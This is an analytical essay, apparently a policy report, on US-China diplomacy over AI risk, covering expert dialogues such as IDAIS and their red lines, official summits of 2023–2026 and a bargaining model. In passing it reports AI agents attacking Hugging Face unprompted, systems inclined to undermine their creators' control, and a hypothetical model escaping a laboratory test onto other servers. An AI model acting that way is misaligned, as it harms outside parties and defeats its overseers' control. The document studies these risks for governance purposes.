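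Chinese officials would need to see American limits that burdened American companies and did not depend on weakening China. Anthropic's proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies partly meets that test. A law that applied to every American developer would go further, since Beijing could not dismiss it as one company's publicity. *China Daily* also complained that the three executives had drafted the rules before saying who could join, so inviting China to help write them would easily answer one objection.

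## What expert dialogues show, and whether they reach leaders

Chinese and Western scientists have been writing proposals for AI rules together since 2023 in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Some of these experts have access to officials. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West. A few of them publish joint statements, which are the clearest record of Chinese and American experts agreeing about the dangers of AI. That agreement can affect a deal only if it reaches Xi and Trump and both accept it.

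### Five meetings of scientists

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio founded it in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu.

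The group first met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, a Berkeley centre that Russell founded, includes a statement signed by 19 people. They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of ability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Developers would have to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a "red line", though the signatories had not yet specified the red lines.

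They did so in Beijing in March 2024, when Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
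- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Words such as "unduly" and "serious" leave room for argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, but whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how much damage counts as serious. Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code, but this does not cross the first line as long as people approve the work. A treaty would need exact thresholds and tests.

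According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 people signed the red lines in Beijing, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release does not name the officials. Hosts often praise their guests' proposals out of politeness, so the enthusiasm is weak evidence of support, but the briefing is a documented route from the scientists to the government.

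In Venice that September, the group turned to how governments could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency planning between states, proof of safety from developers, and research into how to check other people's claims. Governments could make access to their markets depend on compliance, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Futurism complained that the statement was vague about how the catastrophes would happen. The signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Policymakers joined on the second day, but the organisers' summary of the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, does not identify which governments, if any, they came from.

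At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The scientists asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. Afterwards they again briefed senior officials and company executives. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include two people from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research academy.

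The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was about people who misuse AI. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They wanted dangerous hacking abilities to trigger tests and, if necessary, a delayed release, under a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trump's June order fell short of that because its 30-day window was voluntary. The signatories also asked developers of open models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data, and called for compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as a later danger, and said hacking should serve as a warning of it.

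The subject may have changed because Anthropic's Mythos had just shown how well a model could find software flaws, and the scientists expected some damage within a year. They may also have chosen a topic that both governments could discuss, since neither wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals. The London statement is therefore the easiest of the five to turn into policy, and the least informative about whether anyone would accept limits on the models themselves.

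### What the signatures prove

The four founders signed at all five meetings, and several other people signed more than once. Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend, and organisers seeking consensus have little reason to invite them. We cannot infer from the signatures what share of Chinese or American researchers agree.

The expert dialogues do show that diplomats could overcome the translation problem. The Ditchley statement avoids the ambiguity of 失控 (loss of control) by warning of systems that "completely break away from human control" (完全脱离人类的控制), a phrase that means the same thing in both languages.

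The signatures also show that Beijing tolerates this work. According to the *New York Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, some Chinese participants' institutions depend on state money and advise the government. Their staff would probably not sign repeated warnings alongside foreigners if senior officials objected. The two CAICT signatures are the best evidence of this tolerance, because CAICT helps write China's AI standards. But the leadership gives up almost nothing by tolerating the work, and doing so helps China look responsible.

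A signature also does not bind a company, which can endorse a red line and still release a model that others can use to cross it. Zhang Peng endorsed the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks in 2024, but his company publishes open models, which outsiders can modify. In 2026 the London statement described safeguards against biological misuse, especially on open models, as fragile and routinely bypassed.

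Governments often have different priorities from experts. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its 2026 meeting on AI governance. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Chinese officials can also use scientists' terms to mean something else. In March 2026, government advisers at the Boao Forum in southern China called for "red lines" in AI, but they were worried about jobs and data security, according to Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*.

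### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and other channels

The Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua, began a quieter dialogue in October 2019. The teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation (Brookings, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, 2024). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. At the latest, in Munich in February, more than 40 people tried to clarify what "loss of control" means and discussed terrorists, nuclear weapons and biology, according to CISS (2026). Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, was leading the American team in January 2025.

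Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* credits the dialogue with parallel glossaries of AI terms and with agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi announced the same principle in Lima in November 2024, but no public document shows that they got it from the experts. The American commission on AI had recommended seeking such a promise from China in 2021, so the idea could have reached Biden without the dialogue. The dialogue may still have let Chinese officials test the idea before Xi committed to it.

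In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant in the talks who used to work in government, says experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or 50-page studies. He does not think a Track II dialogue can claim better access than official talks. Edelman also says Chinese participants have admitted that their government cannot keep up with the pace of AI, which officials seldom say in public.

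Other channels mix officials with experts. Chinese government agencies sent people to a "Track 1.5" dialogue with the Asia Society in August 2026, where AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which cites China's state broadcaster. In October 2025, former officials and experts in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed on recommendations to both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). In May 2026, Singapore convened scientists for a second time to set priorities for safety research. Governments also commission experts directly. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 British summit, which led to the yearly report that Bengio chairs. China was among the countries that nominated or supported the report's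 contributors, according to Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026).

### How expert views reach China's leaders

Lectures to the Politburo are the best-documented route by which experts reach China's leaders. Zheng Nanning gave the one on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told a Shanghai conference that AI that ran its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI points out that he had not previously spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI. We can only presume that he told the Politburo about this view.

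CAICT provides a second link between the dialogues and China's leaders. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same conference that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and two of his staff signed the scientists' Shanghai statement that week. In January 2026 Yu lectured the Politburo, and at that session Xi named technology getting out of control as a risk. But the session covered future industries in general, and Party staff had probably written Xi's remarks beforehand. Yu might have influenced the drafters, or they might have chosen him because they already agreed with him.

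Meetings are a third route to leaders. In July 2025 Hinton, Yao and Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, a Politburo member who runs the Party in Shanghai. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss-of-control risks he was talking about in public, but the readouts do not specify the risks discussed with either official.

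Some experts hold advisory posts. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, chairs the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. The post lets him influence principles and draft rules, but it does not give him direct access to Xi. Yao wrote to Xi, who replied in June 2024, praising his 20 years of teaching in China and encouraging him to train more scientists. The published reply does not mention AI risk.

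Shared vocabulary is much weaker evidence that experts' ideas reach leaders. Xi's "international public good" may resemble the scientists' wording, but Chinese leaders had used the phrase for years about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Yu called AI a "double-edged sword" a year before Xi did, but that image is a cliché.

In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the "highest echelons" of China's leadership were increasingly wary of catastrophic AI risks. Xi's later warnings make that more plausible. The briefings show that he could have learned of the danger from these scientists, but he could also have heard about it from Chinese intelligence, foreign news or his own technical agencies.

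### How expert views reach American leaders

American experts have more ways to reach leaders, and most of them are public. Bengio and Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, three months before Ditchley. Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University to Biden's White House. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, signed the Venice statement and then helped lead the expert group that advised California's governor. The state passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

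These routes reach senators, advisers and a governor more reliably than they reach Trump. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts mention briefings for senior Chinese officials but none for senior American ones. Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His remark is unusually direct evidence that an expert warning reached the top of the administration.

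Company executives have had more visible success with Trump than experts have. Musk and Zuckerberg, for example, lobbied against his AI order just before he called off the signing in May 2026. Chinese experts have to get past Party staff to reach the leader, while American experts can speak freely but still lose the argument to someone with direct access to the president. AI expertise was also missing from the official talks of 2024, to which Beijing sent foreign policy specialists, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

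### What surveys show

There is little survey evidence comparing experts in the two countries, and the clearest comparison dates from 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of those contacted replied, 352 in all. Respondents estimated how long it would be until there was an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had taken it in the United States.

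On those figures, the Chinese-educated researchers expected human-level AI almost half a century sooner, which contradicts the common idea that AGI is an American preoccupation. However, many people who study in China go on to work in American laboratories, the groups were small, and everyone answered six years before ChatGPT. Across the whole sample, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent.

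Kimmel, a former American diplomat, ran a more recent poll on what the governments could usefully discuss. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety, to rate 12 topics from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance of progress. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic.

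Kimmel recruited the 13 people from his own contacts and through referrals, so the averages mean little, and the poll does not compare Americans with Chinese. The difference between the groups is still useful. People who meet to discuss AI safety may overestimate what governments will agree to, because their counterparts already share their concern. The former officials may be too pessimistic because their own talks failed. Nobody seems to have published a recent survey that asks policy experts in both countries the same questions about AGI dates and catastrophe. Track II organisers could run one among their own participants at little cost.

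### The missile-defence precedent

The best historical evidence that experts can change a rival government's mind comes from missile defence. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met at Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, told Kosygin that building defences against missiles would feed the arms race. Kosygin rejected the idea and, as McNamara later recalled, answered angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral.

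McNamara reasoned, against common sense, that building a missile defence could leave a country facing more warheads than before. Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack if 400 of its warheads would reach their targets in retaliation, and expects 500 to survive a first strike. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, only 250 will get through, so the country now needs 800 survivors and builds more missiles. Defences can also make a crisis more dangerous by rewarding whoever strikes first, because they work better against the few missiles left after a surprise attack than against a full salvo.

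In May 1972, five years after Glassboro, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each country to two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each site.

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits a network of experts with spreading the theory of arms control. American strategists at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT developed it around 1960, and several of them or their allies joined the Kennedy administration. They then introduced it to Soviet scientists and officials at unofficial meetings, and later in negotiations. In Adler's account, experts produce many ideas, and leaders select those that suit their political needs.

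Matthew Evangelista concentrates on the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). At the Pugwash conferences, scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defences at the 1964 meeting in India, and the Soviet participants were at first unconvinced. Evangelista argues that such contacts mattered because some of these scientists could take the arguments to officials in Moscow. He thinks outsiders in a centralised state struggle to reach the few people who decide, but those people can change policy quickly once persuaded. In the United States, he thinks, outsiders can get a hearing more easily but have more trouble making a policy last.

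The rival explanations do not depend on expert influence. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States in 1967 and more by 1970, so by then it had a deterrent that American defences could threaten. The defence around Moscow was expensive and unimpressive. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which made any defence easier to overwhelm. Nixon's missile defence programme, which survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, gave Moscow a reason to negotiate limits.

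Parity probably explains why Soviet leaders became willing to sign, but it explains less well why they accepted McNamara's reasoning so readily. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Party leadership a month after Glassboro in favour of a moratorium on missile defences, and asked to publish an article on it. The leaders refused. So one of their own scientists had made the argument to them before they changed course, but this documented attempt did not persuade them. The experts most likely gave leaders a ready-made explanation and a form of agreement, which became useful when the military balance shifted.

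The case shows that a leader's first refusal may not be final, and that AI experts should have their argument ready before he wants to hear it. Evangelista's account also fits China, where Party staff control access to Xi. Lectures and private briefings are therefore more promising than public statements, provided that scientists use them to warn of the danger.

The comparison fails on several points, most of which make an AI agreement harder. Kosygin already knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and he and McNamara disagreed only about whether defences made it more likely. AI scientists have to convince leaders that a catastrophe is possible. Satellites could photograph radars and missile launchers, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Both governments owned their missile programmes, while private companies build most advanced AI and earn money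 from it. The treaty also restricted a technology that did not work well, which is easier to give up than one that does.

Parity may matter most, since Moscow refused to limit defences while it was behind and agreed after it had caught up in missiles. Kimmel thinks the better parallel for AI is China's current nuclear build-up, in which Beijing appears to want to catch up before it negotiates. If Xi reasons that way about AI, persuading him that the danger is real would not be enough to get an agreement while American models remain well ahead. There is also less time, because eight years passed between the Pugwash paper and the ABM Treaty, while the scientists in London expected small groups to have some of a state's hacking abilities within one year.

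## What the official talks of 2023 to 2026 show

American and Chinese officials have announced only one meeting devoted to AI, a day of talks in Geneva in May 2024. They have otherwise discussed it at summits and in trade talks. Each government publishes its own account afterwards, and they seldom issue a joint text, so we have to compare the two accounts to see what they agreed on.

| Contact | Who took part | American account | Chinese account | Missing from both |
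|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | A government dialogue on AI, no danger named | Any limit on AI in weapons |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Officials from the White House and State Department; a Chinese foreign ministry director and other agencies | Views exchanged on safety; worry about misuse, including by China | Views exchanged on risk; protest against American restrictions | Any agreement, or a date for a second round |
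| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Any way to check |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | No technology issues in the readout | No technology issues in the readout | AI |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer; Vice Premier He Lifeng | Proposed alerts about AI incidents that affect national security | "AI-related issues", no danger named | Chip controls |
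| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits; an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and the same channel; misuse and abuse of AI | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xi urged coordination on safety risks and human control | A joint text |

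### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

A few days before the Woodside summit, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. At the summit, they announced only that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems, while the Chinese foreign ministry listed them among several new channels without stating their purpose.

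Those talks took place in Geneva six months later. In the Chinese statement, the first subject of discussion was the risks of AI technology, and both sides described how they saw those risks and what they were doing about them. The Chinese delegation also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Its protest against American "restrictions and suppression" came last in the statement, in one sentence. The official statements therefore support only part of the usual account, in which the Americans came to discuss risk and the Chinese came to complain about export controls.

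The Americans complained too. The White House said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China. Each government left the other's complaint out of its own statement. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology controls, so the Chinese diplomats probably protested for the record, without expecting a concession. But the statements don't show how much time the two sides spent on each subject, so the Americans in the room could be right that they heard mostly about chips.

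Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The delegation lacked AI experts, but it included officials from the science ministry and the state planning agency, so Beijing did not treat the meeting as pure diplomacy. The two governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. In September China did not endorse principles on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both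 governments published the commitment in almost the same words.

This is still the clearest commitment on AI that leaders of the two countries have shared. Neither country had to give up much to make it, since neither is known to have planned to let software launch its missiles. The promise covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it, so a leader with ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would be keeping the promise if he ordered the launch himself.

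### From Beijing to Washington

AI was discussed "lightly" when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, which notes that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the technology issues between the two countries. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* treats the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

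The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США предложили Китаю обмениваться уведомлениями в сфере безопасности ИИ* that Trump and Xi discussed possible consultations on AI in Beijing, and that their governments planned to hold interagency consultations in September. No public account shows that these took place separately from that month's trade talks in New York.

At the New York talks, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Kommersant reports that the agenda also included keeping dangerous AI tools away from criminals and other non-state groups, risks common to American and Chinese systems, and models with open and closed weights. Stanciuc (2026)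 reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of these discussions.

The Chinese side said almost nothing. He Lifeng left without speaking to reporters, and Xinhua's short account, which China Daily printed as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ended with a single sentence on AI. He Lifeng probably had no authority to announce anything before Xi met Trump. Indifference or disagreement is less likely, because Beijing accepted the proposal within a week.

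The two governments' announcements at the end of the Washington summit have nearly identical wording, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, and Beijing "in" November. Both called it the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the New York talks as the first.

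### What to call the dialogue

The White House's claim that Beijing had agreed to say "super intelligence" is doubtful. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When asked about the name, the ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Xi may have said something polite in the room, but his government accepted the US use of the term without adopting it.

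The episode is a reason for caution about American accounts of what Xi has accepted. The White House claimed an agreement that public Chinese documents did not support, and its claims about private conversations are harder to check.

More importantly, the two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (according to Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The day Stan's article appeared, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and said that the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

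In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further, telling two American visitors that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His offer shows that Beijing was asking for a wider agenda than Washington would accept. It does not prove that he fears AI, because China would gain standing from writing the world's rules with the United States.

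The two sides came closer on the dangers. Chinese foreign minister Wang said after the Washington summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). US Treasury secretary Bessent expected future discussions to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He was more specific than Wang about loss of control, although analysts usually expect American officials to avoid the subject.

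### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, but Xi still raised AI at the meeting. He said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology "always" under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

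The next day, Bessent gave a narrower account, telling the television channel CNBC that both leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two accounts are compatible, since Xinhua reported what Xi urged about AI in general and Bessent reported an agreement about one use of it. But Xinhua did not mention military decisions, so Bessent's word is the only evidence for the agreement. That is weak evidence after the dispute over the name, although the commitment is plausible because Xi had already accepted a similar one for nuclear weapons.

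If Xi did agree, his new promise is broader than the one he made in Lima, because it covers ordinary military operations as well as nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" without being in control, for example by approving a list of targets he has no time to read. Nobody has said what makes an operation "major", so a drone that chose its own targets in a border skirmish might fall outside the promise.

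The subject suited both governments because, as Bessent said, it had "nothing to do with competition". A rule about who gives military orders does not slow American laboratories down, and Bessent said in the same interview that they had to keep their lead. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

Trump made the broadest claim on 20 November, when he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that he did not describe the guardrails or say when the governments would negotiate them. In late September he had said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. In Shenzhen he still opposed global regulation, though he may see no contradiction,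 since a pact between two countries is not global. He also had troubles at home, where voters had turned against data centres and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

As of late November, Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Whether the channel works

By 21 November neither government had announced that the incident channel was open or that the new dialogue had held a session. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operating. He had expected the Shenzhen summit to "advance" the dialogue, so American officials might count the summit as the exchange they had promised by November, though neither side has publicly described it that way.

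Other bodies from the same summits moved faster than the AI talks. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Board of Trade, which the leaders had discussed in May, met by video on 13 November and planned a meeting of its farm working group. Both governments may care less about AI than about farm trade, and AI may also be harder to negotiate. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that governments might start there to build trust.

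The channel also lacks a definition of an incident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An officer on duty could tell whether that had happened. For AI, Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped from a test in a British laboratory and reached an American company's servers, Beijing might not know, Washington might think London should make the call, and all three might prefer to say nothing while investigators were still working.

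Washington also could not have sent a useful alert about the Hugging Face breach until OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An agreement to exchange alerts will achieve little until both governments require companies to report such escapes.

Political disputes could also close the channel. UA.News reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but seldom used it. An AI channel might likewise be suspended during a crisis over something else, when a strange cyberattack would be easiest to mistake for a deliberate one.

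### Attention, requests and refusals

The record doesn't fit the pattern we would expect if unequal attention were blocking an agreement, in which one government kept asking for talks while the other failed to reply, sent junior officials or let meetings lapse.

Washington asked for the nuclear promise in 2024 and the incident channel in 2026, and Beijing agreed to both, the second within days. Beijing asked for common rules with a role for the United Nations, and Washington refused. It is less clear which government first wanted the talks that Biden and Xi announced at Woodside. China requested the 11 November 2026 phone call between its foreign minister and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, but the call concerned Trump's visit, and the two governments' published accounts, as VOA describes them, don't mention AI.

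Neither leadership seems to have given AI much time at these meetings. It was seventh of eight items on the Chinese list from the Washington meeting, and Trump announced the joint guardrails in the middle of a long statement on topics including Iran and the Federal Reserve. The two leaders differed more in how they spoke about AI in public. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control.

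AI hardly featured in the Beijing talks in May, but by September both governments wanted a channel for emergencies. The Hugging Face breach and Xi's warning in Shanghai about loss of control came in between. Events seem to have moved both governments in the same direction within a few months, which would be surprising if one of them were permanently indifferent to AI.

The refusals in the record have other explanations:

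- Washington would not discuss chip controls in Geneva, because it regarded them as a matter of national security.
- Beijing suspended nuclear talks in 2024 to punish Washington over Taiwan, an example of linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on another.
- Kratsios rejected global governance because he thought it would constrain American companies.
- China gave no clear public reason for staying out of the Seoul principles, so mistrust, objections to the wording and lack of interest are all possible. Its agreement in Lima two months later makes lack of interest the least likely.

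None of these disputes was about verification, because neither side has publicly proposed anything that inspectors would need to check.

Inattention is most likely to have held up the talks in the two years between the meetings in Geneva and Beijing. There may have been no second round because neither side pressed for one. Biden's officials were running out of time, and Trump's officials spent 2025 removing safety rules and fighting a trade war. If inattention was the cause, much of it was probably in Washington, whereas people who say that unequal concern about AI stands in the way usually mean that China is less concerned. But China was angry about American chip export controls throughout that period, and we don't know whether it would have accepted an invitation.

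The talks leave a large gap in the evidence because they have covered only exchanges of views, alerts and promises to keep humans in charge. A leader who hardly thought about catastrophic AI could agree to all of these. Trump's joint guardrails could be the first harder test if his officials give them any content, such as a shared rule that companies must test new models for hacking ability before release. Beijing might ask how it could check American compliance, which would point to mistrust. It might ask for chips in return, or not answer at all.

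## Whether unequal salience can block a bargain

Neither government has publicly asked the other to limit how powerful an AI system its companies may build. The claim that unequal concern prevents such a limit therefore rests on reasoning more than on the record of the talks. The argument has four steps:

1. Some deal to limit dangerous AI exists that both governments would accept if they were equally informed about the danger.
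2. One leadership pays less attention to the danger than the other, or believes in it less.
3. That leadership therefore demands more than the other will give, or doesn't negotiate.
4. So the two governments make no deal.

The argument that unequal salience blocks a bargain works only if the two leaderships differ enough to rule out every possible deal. It also combines two different problems. If a leader has never thought about the danger but would worry after a good briefing, someone has to brief him. If he has heard the evidence and doesn't believe it, the other government has to persuade him or offer him something in return.

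### Why a costly race leaves room for a deal

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight wars when war destroys things both sides value. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. In his example, two players can split $100 if they agree how. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits are the bargaining range.

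Racing to build advanced AI is a similar gamble, since each country might win a prize but both risk a catastrophe. That risk makes a deal attractive, as the $20 cost of fighting does in Fearon's example. But leaders can disagree about whether an AI race is dangerous, while everybody knows that war is costly. The bargaining range shrinks as leaders see less danger.

Beliefs about winning can also block a bargain. If each of Fearon's players felt sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 could give both that much.

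### A toy example

Suppose two governments, A and B, negotiate over the benefits of advanced AI. A share of the benefits could mean a quota of computing power, part of the market or access to the other's best models. Each government can accept a share or race for everything. It accepts a share *s* if

*sV − c ≥ (1 − r)wV − rL*

*V* is the value of the prize, *c* is what the government gives up by complying with the deal, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. *r* is the government's estimate of the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is its estimate of its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The left side is the government's payoff from a deal, which we assume removes the danger of catastrophe. The right side is its expected payoff from racing.

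In this invented example, *V* and *L* are 100 and *c* is 10. A is slightly ahead, so its chance of winning is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. If both governments see a 20 percent risk, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 28 to A. An agreement must also cover A's compliance cost of 10, so A needs 38, or 0.38 of the prize. The same calculation gives 0.22 for B. Together they need 0.60 of the prize, which leaves 0.40 to bargain over.

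| Beliefs | A's minimum share | B's minimum share | Sum | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see a 20 percent risk | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only A sees a risk | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Only A sees a risk, and B also puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.08 | No |
| Neither sees a risk | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No |

When B stops believing in the danger, its minimum share of the prize rises from 0.22 to 0.50. A deal is still possible, but A would get between 0.38 and 0.50 of the prize, whereas before it could have got up to 0.78.

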